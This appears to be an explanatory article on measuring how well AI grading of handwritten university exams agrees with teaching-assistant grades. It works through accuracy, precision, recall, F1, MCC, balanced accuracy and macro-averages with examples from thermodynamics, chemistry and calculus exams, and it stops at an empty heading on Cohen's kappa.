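# Validating AI grades against teaching-assistant grades: accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and regression diagnostics

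## What is compared: AI grades, TA grades and the four possible outcomes

In AI grading, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, scores student work that older grading software could not handle, such as derivations, sketches, explanations and half-finished calculations. The model receives the marking scheme and a student's answer, often as a scan of handwriting, and returns points, usually with a short justification. Researchers mostly study AI grading in large university courses, where teaching assistants (TAs) would otherwise do the marking. To check the AI's grades, researchers usually have the AI and the TAs grade the same work and compare the results.

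Researchers report the results as accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and as the slope, offset and R² of a regression line. Any of these statistics can look good while something is wrong with the grades, often because of what the researchers compared and where the human grades came from.

### Rubrics and levels of comparison

A rubric divides the marking scheme for a problem into items, each with its own points. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), a paper on the grading platform of the same name, describes two kinds of rubric. An additive rubric awards points for correct components, and a subtractive one deducts points for common errors.

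In January 2024, engineering students at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland, took a thermodynamics exam with an additive rubric. The exam had four problems in 18 parts, worth 65 points, and the nominal pass mark was 26. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) reproduces the rubric for the first problem, about a cooled chemical reactor. Its 22 items, in five parts, are worth 15 points in total. A correct energy balance around the reactor earns one point, two enthalpy values earn half a point each, and the resulting heat flow earns another half.

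One student's exam has grades at five levels: the rubric item, the problem part, the problem, the exam total, and pass or fail. Researchers can compare AI and TA grades at any level, but the results may differ between levels because errors in opposite directions cancel when points are added together.

Kortemeyer and colleagues give an example from the now-outdated GPT-4. For one student's solution to the reactor problem, the TAs gave 11.5 points and the AI gave an average of 11.535 over ten runs. Totals this close were rare in that study, and the grades on individual items matched much less well. On five items the TAs gave nothing, while the AI gave between 59% and 92% of the available credit, 2.685 points in all. On the other 17 items the TAs gave full credit, and the AI fell short by 2.65 points in all. The two errors cancel to within a few hundredths of a point. Kortemeyer (2026), in *What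 a difference two years make*, constructs the extreme case of a part with four one-point items, where the TAs credit the first two and the AI credits the last two, so both award two points but disagree on every item.

Which level matters depends on how the grades will be used. A student who wants to know which step went wrong needs each item to be graded correctly, whereas a decision about who has to repeat the exam depends only on whether the total reaches the pass mark. Sometimes the available records limit the choice. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, wanted to check GPT-5 item by item, but the course's spreadsheets held only the TAs' sum for each problem. They therefore typed in 6,631 item decisions by hand from the scanned exams (349 students times 19 items).

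### The four outcomes

When a grade is a plain yes or no, the AI and the TA can combine in four ways.

- **True positive**: the AI gives credit and so did the TA. The student gets the points whoever does the grading.
- **True negative**: the AI withholds credit and so did the TA. The student gets nothing from either.
- **False positive**, or over-credit: the AI gives credit that the TA withheld. The student gains points, and may go on believing that a wrong answer was right.
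- **False negative**, or under-credit: the AI withholds credit that the TA gave. The student loses points, and may start to doubt a correct answer.

"Positive" means only that the AI gave credit, and "true" means only that the TA agreed. The same terms apply to whole exams, so an error can involve half a point or a failed course. For a whole exam, a false positive is a student whom the AI passed and the TAs failed, and a false negative is one whom the AI failed and the TAs passed.

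Undeserved credit is discovered less often than wrongly denied credit. In a chemistry exam at ETH, students had to write the equation for forming sodium hydride from its elements, and the AI gave full points to an answer whose charges did not balance. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, remark that students do not usually complain about points for wrong answers, so such an error would go uncorrected. On another question, the AI mistook the energy axis of a student's diagram for an electron and gave no credit for a correct sketch, a grade the student would have had good reason to appeal.

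Teachers may be a weaker safeguard against harsh grades when they believe an AI assigned them. In an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, teachers reviewed identical work with a score labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the gap in grading fairness was 22% larger when a too-harsh score had the AI label. For too-lenient scores, the label made no significant difference. Both kinds of error can also affect what students learn. *Am I Wrong or Is the Autograder Wrong* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effects of each separately for students doing code-reading exercises.

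### Twenty invented items

Suppose that a TA has graded 20 rubric items, worth one point each, and marked 12 correct and 8 incorrect. The share that the TA marked correct, here 60%, is the base rate. The AI has graded the same items and was free to give partial credit:

| TA's mark | AI's credit for each item, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Correct (12 items) | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 90, 80, 80, 60, 40, 30, 0 |
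| Incorrect (8 items) | 100, 60, 30, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

To sort these items into the four outcomes, someone has to decide how much credit counts as "correct". That cut-off is the correctness threshold. Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, illustrate it with an item for which the AI gives 30% credit: the item counts as incorrect if the threshold is 0.5 and as correct if the threshold is 0.1. With a threshold of 50%, the invented items fall out like this:

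| | AI: correct | AI: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TA: correct** | 9 true positives | 3 false negatives | 12 |
| **TA: incorrect** | 2 false positives | 6 true negatives | 8 |
| **Total** | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Now move the threshold and leave every AI grade as it is:

| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Items on which AI and TA agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
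| 20% | 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 100% | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

The number of false negatives has gone from one to seven, although no answer was regraded. Raising the threshold can only turn an AI "correct" into an AI "incorrect", so over-credit falls or stays the same, while under-credit rises or stays the same. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found this pattern in the thermodynamics exam. When any partial credit counted as correct, the AI missed very few of the answers that the TAs had marked correct, but it also credited many that they had not. When only full credit counted, the AI was usually right to mark an answer correct, but it missed many that the TAs had marked correct. A table of outcomes is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, since the counts depend on the threshold as well as the AI.

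If "correct" means credit at or above the threshold, then a threshold of zero makes every answer correct, even a blank one. Kortemeyer and Nöhl avoid this by requiring credit above zero.

Partial credit from the TAs is a more serious complication. In the thermodynamics exam, the TAs almost always gave all or nothing on an item, so only the AI's grades needed a threshold. In the chemistry exam, quarter points were common, and Cvengros and Kortemeyer applied the same threshold to both graders. The base rate then changes with the threshold, because an answer that got half the points from the TA counts as correct at 50% and incorrect at 60%. The table also doesn't show how large a disagreement is. If the TA gives one point on a two-point question and the threshold is 50%, an AI grade of two points is a true positive, although it is double the TA's. An AI grade of 0.75 points is a false negative,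 although the graders are only a quarter of a point apart.

### Where the TA grades come from

Everything so far treats the TA's mark as correct. Many papers call it the "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the known correct label. The way the mark is produced varies from course to course, and it differed between the two ETH exams.

In thermodynamics, two TAs graded each problem, using a sample solution with points attached to the steps. A third TA regraded the exam of any student whose average was low enough to require repeating the semester. Even here, the reference grades are partly reconstructed, because for the 2026 comparison Kortemeyer added up the awards in the TAs' detailed grading sheets and counted blank cells as zero. Seven totals in the source workbook did not match those in its summary.

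The chemistry course gave each question, or part of a question, to a single TA. Before grading alone, the TA graded about twenty solutions with the instructor. They kept a log of unusual solutions and how many points each had earned, so that the next student with the same idea would get the same points. The instructor then briefly audited all the exams, and students could contest their scores. Only about a third of the students came to look, and fewer than a handful of errors turned up.

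When one TA grades each question, every student is graded equally strictly, which is fair between students and gives the AI a consistent target. But if the TA is consistently too strict on some point, there is no second grade to reveal it, and Cvengros and Kortemeyer note that they had no independent double scoring to estimate how much two human graders would differ. Two TAs per problem are more likely to catch a mistake. However, the AI's grade is still compared with a single recorded grade, which doesn't show whether the TAs first disagreed.

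Treating TA grades as "ground truth" is a convention, and the researchers mostly admit this. In the calculus study, Kortemeyer and colleagues set their standard by "assuming that all TA decisions were correct". Cvengros and Kortemeyer concede that "operational reference standard" might be a better name. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, a study of calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use TA scores only as a reference, on the grounds that many partly correct solutions have no unique correct score. A rubric narrows the range of scores, but two competent graders can still differ on how much credit to give a sound method with a wrong sign.

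Other cases are plain mistakes. A question in the chemistry exam asked what mercury-203 decays into, and the answer is thallium, Tl. The AI read one student's answer as Ti, titanium, and gave no points. The TA gave full credit, probably after misreading the handwriting. If so, the AI was right, but the table records its grade as a false negative. Only studies with more than one human grader can show how far such errors distort the measures.

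### Two questions

Researchers use accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to assess how often the AI and the TA reach the same decision about the same piece of work. To check whether one of them systematically gives more points, they mainly use the slope and offset of a regression line.

In the invented example both answers come straight from the table. Every false positive adds a point to the AI's total relative to the TA's, and every false negative takes one away. The number of disagreements is therefore the *sum* of false positives and false negatives, and the AI's surplus of points is the *difference*:

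| Threshold | Disagreements | AI's points minus TA's points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| 50% | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 100% | 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 − 7 = −6 |

At a 50% threshold, the AI is nearly as lenient as the TA overall, but it disagrees with the TA on a quarter of the items. The choice of threshold also determines whether the AI appears lenient or harsh.

Across 3,945 quiz answers, Yu and colleagues found that the AI gave 0.40 points less than the TAs on average, but the gap varied much more than that from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of 1.12 points. They attributed the cases where the AI graded far lower mostly to misread handwriting and occasional leniency by the TAs. The average gap alone cannot show whether the AI was too harsh or the TAs were too lenient.

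## Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 when most answers are right or most are wrong

Researchers compute accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from the counts of the four outcomes. Each measure omits some information, which matters most when the base rate is far from one half. In an exam that most students pass, a grader who passed all the students without reading their answers would score well on several of these measures.

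### Passing and failing in the 2024 thermodynamics exam

For the ETH thermodynamics exam, Kortemeyer and colleagues compared the AI's pass/fail results with the TAs' for 252 students. The tools date from spring 2024 and are now outdated. Mathpix, a program that turns handwriting into machine-readable text, transcribed the scans with help from GPT-4V, and GPT-4-32k graded the transcripts. Kortemeyer reports that a 2026 system's totals on the same exam follow the TAs' far more closely, but the older results clearly show how the measures can disagree.

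The researchers set a separate pass mark for the AI's scores, using the same rule that had given 26 points for the TAs' scores. They started at 25 points, half of the best AI score, and moved the mark to the next gap in the distribution, at 24.

They report a precision of 0.9468 and a recall of 0.4972. With 252 students, only one set of whole numbers fits both figures. A precision of 0.9468 means 89 correct passes out of 94, or 178 out of 188. With 178 correct passes, though, the recall would mean that the TAs had passed 358 students, more than were in the study. So the AI passed 94 students, 89 of them in agreement with the TAs, and the TAs passed 179. The rest follows by subtraction:

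| | AI: pass | AI: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TA: pass** | 89 true positives | 90 false negatives | 179 |
| **TA: fail** | 5 false positives | 68 true negatives | 73 |
| **Total** | 94 | 158 | 252 |

The table below gives each measure's formula and the question it answers, with TP, TN, FP and FN for the four counts.

| Measure | Question | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often do the AI and the TAs agree? | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 157/252 = 0.62 |
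| Precision | When the AI passes a student, how often did the TAs? | TP / (TP + FP) | 89/94 = 0.95 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Of the students the TAs passed, what share did the AI pass? | TP / (TP + FN) | 89/179 = 0.50 |
| Specificity | Of the students the TAs failed, what share did the AI fail? | TN / (TN + FP) | 68/73 = 0.93 |
| Negative predictive value | When the AI fails a student, how often did the TAs? | TN / (TN + FN) | 68/158 = 0.43 |
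| F1 | Are precision and recall both high? | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 178/273 = 0.65 |
| F2 | The same, but with recall weighted more heavily | 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP) | 445/810 = 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | How well does the AI do on passes and fails, if both groups count equally? | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.71 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | How strongly do the AI's and the TAs' decisions correlate? | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.40 |

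F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean lies nearer the smaller of its two numbers. Here F1 is 0.65, while the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.72.

Precision and negative predictive value measure how often the TAs agreed with the AI's passes and fails, while recall and specificity measure how often the AI agreed with the TAs'. A student whom the AI has failed would want to know the negative predictive value. It was 0.43, so the TAs passed more than half of the students the AI failed. An examiner who wants to accept the AI's passes without checking them needs the precision. Kortemeyer and colleagues conclude that the AI was precise in identifying exams that should pass, but that a human still had to grade the ones it failed.

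They also repeated the comparison after dropping 40 exams on which the AI's repeated scores varied too much or its total was below one point. Precision rose to 0.9589 and recall fell to 0.4698. Working back from these figures as before gives 70 true positives, 3 false positives, 79 false negatives and 60 true negatives. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.61, because the AI had agreed with the TAs on 27 of the 40 dropped exams, a higher rate than on the rest. Judged by precision alone, the filter would have seemed to improve the grading.

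### A grader that passes everyone

Whether an accuracy of 0.62 is good depends on what a grader could achieve with no information about the students. Two such graders are easy to work out. One passes everyone, and the other tosses a fair coin for each student (the figures are what it would get on average):

| Measure | The 2024 AI | Passes everyone | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
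| Precision | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| F2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.40 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |

The grader that passes everyone beats the AI on accuracy, F1 and F2. On F2, the AI is barely better than the coin.

The TAs passed 71% of the students, so a grader that passes everyone has an accuracy of 0.71. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, call this grader the trivial majority classifier. Its accuracy always equals the share of the larger group, so it would be 0.95 on an exam that 95% of students pass.

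F1 is misleading for a related reason. A grader that passes everyone misses no passes, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the base rate. If the base rate is b, its F1 is 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.83 for b = 0.71. It errs only on the 73 students it should have failed. The gap is so wide on F2 because the AI made 95 errors, nearly all of them missed passes, and F2 counts a missed pass four times as heavily as a wrong pass.

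Balanced accuracy avoids the problem because it gives the 73 failing students, as a group, as much weight as the 179 passing ones. A recall of 1 and a specificity of 0 average to 0.5, which is also the expected score from flipping a coin.

As a rough guide, Cvengros and Kortemeyer regard an F1 above 0.8 as usually strong and one from 0.6 to 0.8 as acceptable, while an F1 below 0.5 may be a sign that the predictions are unreliable. They also warn that accuracy misleads when some outcomes are much more common than others, but F1 has the same problem for a yes/no decision. By the formula above, a grader that passes everyone gets an "acceptable" F1 if at least 43% of students actually pass, and a "strong" one if at least two thirds do. It would be more informative to report the base rate and this trivial grader's F1 next to the AI's own.

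Despite this comparison, the AI's grades had some use. The TAs had passed 95% of the students the AI passed and 57% of those it failed, so an examiner could use the AI's grades to decide which exams to check first. Passing everyone would not separate the students this way, and flipping a coin would do so only by luck.

### What F1 leaves out

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. If another 100 students had handed in blank exams and both the AI and the TAs had failed them all, accuracy would have risen from 0.62 to 0.73 and specificity from 0.93 to 0.97, but F1 would have stayed at 0.65.

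Ignoring true negatives makes more sense in information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents, where F1 became popular. According to Chicco and Jurman, the measure first appeared in ecology in 1948, and van Rijsbergen rediscovered it for information retrieval in the 1970s. A search engine correctly leaves out an enormous number of irrelevant documents, and counting them as successes would make any search engine look excellent. In grading, however, a true negative is a wrong answer that the AI recognised as wrong, and recognising wrong answers is a large part of a grader's job.

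Blank answers are an exception, since giving zero to an empty page takes no skill. It can be reasonable to leave them out, but they have to be identified correctly. In their rubric-item study of the thermodynamics exam, Kortemeyer and Nöhl excluded every problem part on which the AI had given zero for all items, assuming the student had skipped it. The TAs had given some credit on 43% of those parts, a figure that Kortemeyer highlights in the 2026 comparison. The exclusion therefore removed false negatives as well as blank answers, which inflated recall and F1.

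F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive, because it leaves out true negatives. So far, a pass has been the positive outcome, but a university that wanted to find struggling students early might reasonably choose a fail instead. The 68 agreed fails then become true positives, the 90 students whom only the AI failed become false positives, and the 5 whom only the TAs failed become false negatives. F1 falls from 0.65 to 136/231 = 0.59, although no student's grade has changed. The F1 of the grader that passes everyone falls from 0.83 to 0, because it now has no true positives.

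Accuracy, balanced accuracy and MCC are the same under either labelling. Chicco and Jurman mention that F1 could be repaired by computing it under both labellings and taking the average. That would give 0.62 for the AI and 0.42 for passing everyone, a much more sensible ranking, but they add that the procedure is biased and far from standard practice.

### The same AI at different base rates

Base rates vary widely even within one exam. In the calculus exam that GPT-5 graded, Kortemeyer and colleagues found that almost all students got the first three rubric items of a differential-equation problem right, and almost none got the last one. An AI whose recall and specificity stay fixed while the base rate changes can show how this affects the measures.

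Let b be the base rate, r the recall and s the specificity. Of all the answers, a share b × r are correct and get credit from the AI. Another share, (1 − b) × (1 − s), are incorrect but get credit anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − s)]

Suppose recall and specificity are both 0.9, so the AI agrees with the TA on 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones. On an item that 100 of 1,000 students got right, the AI credits 90 of the correct answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the answers it credits are wrong. On an item that 900 students got right, it credits 810 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones.

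| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Negative predictive value | F1 | F1 if every answer gets credit | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Accuracy is 0.90 in every row only because recall and specificity are equal. In general it is b × r + (1 − b) × s, a weighted average that moves towards recall when most answers are right and towards specificity when most are wrong. An accuracy of 0.90 is far better than guessing when the base rate is 50%, but a grader could match it by giving everyone credit when the base rate is 90%, or by giving no one credit when it is 10%.

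In the top row, where most answers are right, an AI that gets nine in ten decisions right on both kinds of answer has an F1 of 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 for giving credit to every answer. The AI's precision is almost perfect, but half of the answers it marks wrong are right. Students have good reason to doubt the AI when it denies them credit on easy items, and examiners have good reason to doubt it when it gives credit on hard ones.

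The high precision of the 2024 thermodynamics grading is also partly due to the base rate. If an AI with the same recall and specificity had graded an exam that only 30% of students passed, its precision would have been 0.76 instead of 0.95. With a pass rate of 10%, it would have been 0.45. This calculation assumes that recall and specificity are the same on both exams, which is doubtful. Students near the pass mark are the hardest to classify, so both values would probably be lower on an exam with many of them. Still, precision clearly falls with the pass rate, so the precision measured in one course is a poor guide to precision in another unless their base rates are similar.

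The same caution applies to measures pooled over all the items of an exam. Most true positives come from easy items, and most true negatives come from hard ones. An AI could reach a respectable pooled accuracy by giving credit on the easy items and withholding it on the hard ones, whatever each student wrote. Reporting results separately for each item, alongside its base rate, would reveal this.

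### Does F1 suit imbalanced data?

Many papers recommend F1 when one outcome is much more common than the other. For example, *A machine learning approach for identifying anatomical biomarkers*, a paper on detecting early cognitive impairment, recommends F1 and MCC for imbalanced problems. In the table above, the advice to use F1 works for only one of the two kinds of imbalance.

When correct answers are rare, F1 is more informative than accuracy. At a base rate of 10%, half of the credited answers are wrong, which the F1 of 0.64 reflects better than the accuracy of 0.90. A grader that gives no one credit would also have an accuracy of 0.90, but its F1 would be 0. F1 is also close to MCC when true negatives vastly outnumber all other outcomes, because MCC then approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

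The advice fails when correct answers are common. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved a general version of this. If a classifier has no information and assigns the same probability to every case, it gets the highest expected F1 by calling every case positive, at any base rate. The resulting F1 is close to 0 when positives are rare and close to 1 when they are common. F1 was therefore a reasonable choice for medical screening, where positive cases are rare, but on many exams most answers are correct. An examiner who wants to use F1 on an exam that most students pass should make "fail" the positive outcome.

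Kortemeyer and Nöhl's version of the advice is about imbalance between the errors rather than between the answers. They call F1 especially useful when false positives and false negatives are out of balance. This is partly right, since a harmonic mean falls below the ordinary average when precision and recall are far apart. But for a given number of true positives, F1 depends only on the total number of errors. The 2024 AI wrongly passed 5 students and wrongly failed 90. An AI that wrongly passed 90 and wrongly failed 5, with the same 89 true positives, would have the same F1, though the two situations would be completely different for a university. Precision and recall viewed separately, or the two error counts, show whether the errors are lopsided.

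Choosing a cut-off to maximize F1 can also mean giving credit to answers that are probably wrong. Suppose that an AI gives each answer a probability of being correct, and that these probabilities are calibrated, so about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are correct. Lipton and colleagues showed that the cut-off that maximizes F1 is then half the maximum F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the AI maximizes it by giving credit to every answer with at least a 40% chance of being correct. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, this cut-off cannot exceed 50%.

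An AI tuned for F1 gives credit to some answers that are more likely wrong than right. The cut-off also depends on everyone else's answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct gets credit in a class where the best achievable F1 is 0.5, but not in one where it is 0.8. Lipton and colleagues describe this dependence on the batch as a general property of F1. It may be harmless in their example of tagging articles by topic, but few students would accept that getting a point should depend on how clearly their classmates wrote.

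The result does not apply directly to the correctness threshold from the previous section, because partial credit is not a probability. As Kortemeyer points out, an average of 60% credit on an item determines how many points the student gets, not the chance that the grading decision is right. But an examiner who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F1 is also choosing a rule that depends on the whole class, and on an easy exam that threshold will tend to be generous.

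### The case for MCC and the objections to it

Chicco and Jurman argue that researchers in every field should prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to accuracy and F1 for yes/no decisions. MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the AI's grades and the TAs' grades, with each grade coded as zero or one. It is 1 if the AI and the TAs always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 on average if the AI grades by coin toss.

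Their main argument is that MCC is high only if the AI does well on both the positive and the negative cases. When the AI does better than chance, MCC is the geometric mean of two quantities, recall + specificity − 1 and precision + negative predictive value − 1. For the 2024 exam these are 0.43 and 0.38, which gives an MCC of 0.40. A low value for any of the four measures therefore lowers MCC, whereas F1 can be high even when specificity is zero.

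For a grader that passes everyone, the formula for MCC gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman replace the empty cells of the table with a very small number and let that number approach 0. MCC then also tends to 0, so they assign it that value, which gives this grader the same score as a coin flip.

One objection to MCC is that it changes with the base rate. In the table above it falls from 0.80 to 0.62 when the base rate moves from 50% to 90%, although the AI treats correct and incorrect answers exactly as before. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.90. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) nevertheless favour MCC in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. The better choice seems to depend on the purpose. Balanced accuracy is more useful for comparing an AI's performance on two exams with different pass rates, because the pass rates don't affect it.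 MCC is more useful for judging how far to trust the grades on one particular exam. At a base rate of 90%, half of the answers that the AI marks wrong are actually right, which lowers MCC but not balanced accuracy.

A more serious difficulty arises when one group is tiny. Chicco and Jurman concede that MCC can fluctuate strongly in extreme cases. Take an invented item that 250 of 252 students got right, and let the AI credit 248 of those 250. Everything now depends on the two wrong answers:

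| Wrong answers that the AI marks wrong | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0 of 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

A single student's answer moves MCC by 0.3 or more, and balanced accuracy is just as unstable. Accuracy and F1 barely move, but that does not make them better here, because they would be very high even if the AI could not recognise a wrong answer at all. Two wrong answers are too few to tell whether it can, whichever metric is used. For items like the easiest and hardest ones in the calculus exam, researchers would do better to report the four confusion-matrix counts than any summary metric.

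MCC also shares a limitation with F1. Exchanging the false positives and the false negatives leaves it unchanged, so an AI that wrongly passed 90 students and wrongly failed 5 would have the same MCC of 0.40 as the one that did the reverse. The same is true of accuracy. (Cohen's kappa, another correction for chance agreement, is also popular, but Chicco and Jurman left it out of their comparison because it is very sensitive to how often each grader gives each mark.)

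### How bad is each kind of error?

The F-beta family of measures, to which F1 and F2 belong, does distinguish between the two kinds of error. The general formula is

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

The number β sets the weights. With β = 1, both errors count equally. With β = 2, a false negative weighs four times as much as a false positive, and with β = 0.5 it weighs a quarter as much. For the 2024 exam, the results are very different:

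| | The 2024 AI | Passes everyone | 90 wrong passes and 5 wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| F2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The AI scores better than passing everyone on F0.5 but much worse on F2. The F2 ranking is right if failing a student who deserved to pass is four times as bad as passing one who deserved to fail, because passing everyone then does 73 units of harm and the AI does 365. Most examiners would still reject passing everyone, which suggests that they don't accept those weights.

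Tuning an AI to maximise F-beta makes it give credit even more readily than the metric's weights suggest. If wrongly denying credit is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, an examiner who wants to minimise expected harm should give credit whenever the chance of a correct answer is at least 20%. According to *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019), the cut-off that maximises F-beta is at most 1 / (1 + β²), which is also 20% for F2. The cut-off reaches that value only if the classification is perfect. It is lower for a realistic AI, so an AI tuned for F2 would give points for answers that are very probably wrong.

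Researchers who worked on the same exam have favoured different metrics. Kortemeyer and colleagues reported F2, which favours recall, for the pass/fail results, while Kortemeyer and Nöhl later recommended putting precision first in high-stakes exams. The difference makes sense given what happens after the AI grades. Under the later proposal, credit awarded by the AI can stand, but a human reviews every item it marks incorrect. A false negative then takes some staff time but does the student no harm, while a false positive goes into the record. If the AI's grades count without review, a false negative takes points away from a student who earned them, so recall becomes much more important.

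In the chemistry exam, Cvengros and Kortemeyer considered the choice of threshold mainly from the student's side. Over all question parts, the AI gave less credit than the TAs in 24% of cases and more in 14%. If the course accepted only grades with at least half of the available credit, under-credit fell to 11% of the accepted grades, but over-credit rose to 25%. If it accepted only full marks, under-credit disappeared, because full marks cannot be too low, but over-credit was still 20%. They suggest choosing a threshold that keeps the rate of under-credit of more than a quarter point below a tolerable level, for example 1% to 5%. They describe this as protecting students and acknowledge that the remaining over-credit is a concern for the integrity of the grades.

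Students rarely report undeserved credit, so appeals make the imbalance worse by removing some false negatives and almost no false positives. If all 90 students whom the 2024 AI wrongly failed had appealed successfully, only 5 errors would have remained, all of them wrong passes. The chance to correct wrong fails on appeal is a reason to tolerate some under-credit, but it helps only students who check their grades and are willing to complain.

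Complaints are also a poor measure of how an AI grades. An AI that erred equally often in both directions would still appear harsh, because almost every reported error would be an under-credit. Yu and colleagues sent students the AI's scores and feedback and surveyed them, partly to find misgraded work. They recognised that students may consider the AI too harsh whenever its score is lower than the TA's. To find over-credit, someone has to check a sample of answers that received full marks.

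Instead of using F-beta, an examiner can decide how much worse a wrong pass is than a wrong fail. If it is k times as bad, the harm is 5k + 90 from using the 2024 AI without review, 73k from passing everyone, and 179 from failing everyone. The AI therefore does less harm than passing everyone if k is above about 1.3, and less than failing everyone if k is below 17.8. Some examiners would put k below 1.3 for an introductory course that students can easily repeat, and by their standard the AI would have been worse than passing everyone. For an exam that licenses engineers to design pressure vessels, k could well be above 17.8. The university has to choose k, because neither the AI's results nor the TAs' grades can determine it.

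## Scores with more than two levels: exact match, macro-averages and weighted kappa

Most exam questions allow more than two scores. A two-point question marked in quarter points has nine, from 0 to 2. A correctness threshold reduces these to a yes or no but hides the difference between half marks and full marks. To keep the whole scale, researchers either count exact matches for each score or use a measure that weights each disagreement by its size, usually quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

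### Each score as its own class

Precision, recall and F1 need a yes/no question, so researchers ask one for each possible score: did the grader give exactly this score? Each score becomes a "class" with its own four outcomes. For the class "1.25 points", they are:

- **True positive**: the AI and the TA both gave 1.25 points.
- **False positive**: only the AI gave 1.25 points.
- **False negative**: only the TA gave 1.25 points.
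- **True negative**: neither gave 1.25 points.

When each score is treated as its own class, a false positive does not necessarily mean that the AI gave too much credit. If the AI gives 1.25 points where the TA gave 2, the grade is a false positive for the class "1.25 points", even though the student lost points.

These measures also don't reflect the size of a disagreement. Suppose the TA gives 1.25 points and the AI gives 1.5. This counts as a false negative for 1.25 and a false positive for 1.5. An AI grade of only 0.25 would also produce one false negative and one false positive. Cvengros and Kortemeyer use this example to explain why such measures look low on their chemistry exam, where many parts had quarter-point steps.

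### Macro-averages and micro-averages

Suppose that TAs have graded 100 answers to a two-point question and given 70 twos, 20 ones and 10 zeros. An AI gives every answer a two. Exact agreement is 0.70, and each score has its own precision, recall and F1:

| Score | TAs gave it | AI gave it | Both gave it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
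| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0 |

A macro-average gives each class equal weight, so macro F1 is (0.82 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.27. It is low because the AI never correctly assigns two of the three scores.

A micro-average adds up the counts across score levels and then applies the formula once. Here the sums are 70 true positives, 30 false positives and 30 false negatives, so micro F1 is 140/200 = 0.70. Micro-averaged precision and recall are also 0.70. All three equal exact agreement whenever each answer gets one score from each grader, because every mismatch adds one false positive and one false negative. Reporting all four therefore gives no more information than reporting exact agreement alone.

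Some researchers weight each class's F1 by how often the class occurs. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a paper on scoring argumentative essays, uses this weighted F1 and describes it as accounting for class imbalance. For the AI that always gives a two, weighted F1 is 0.58, about twice the macro F1, because two is the most common score and has 70% of the weight. Weighting brings back much of the problem that macro-averaging was meant to solve.

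With two classes, macro-averaged recall is the balanced accuracy from the previous section, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail".

A weakness of macro-averages is that rare scores count as much as common ones. If the TAs had given 1.5 points to only one answer, that answer would determine a quarter of the macro-averaged recall.

### Cohen's kappa and its weighted version

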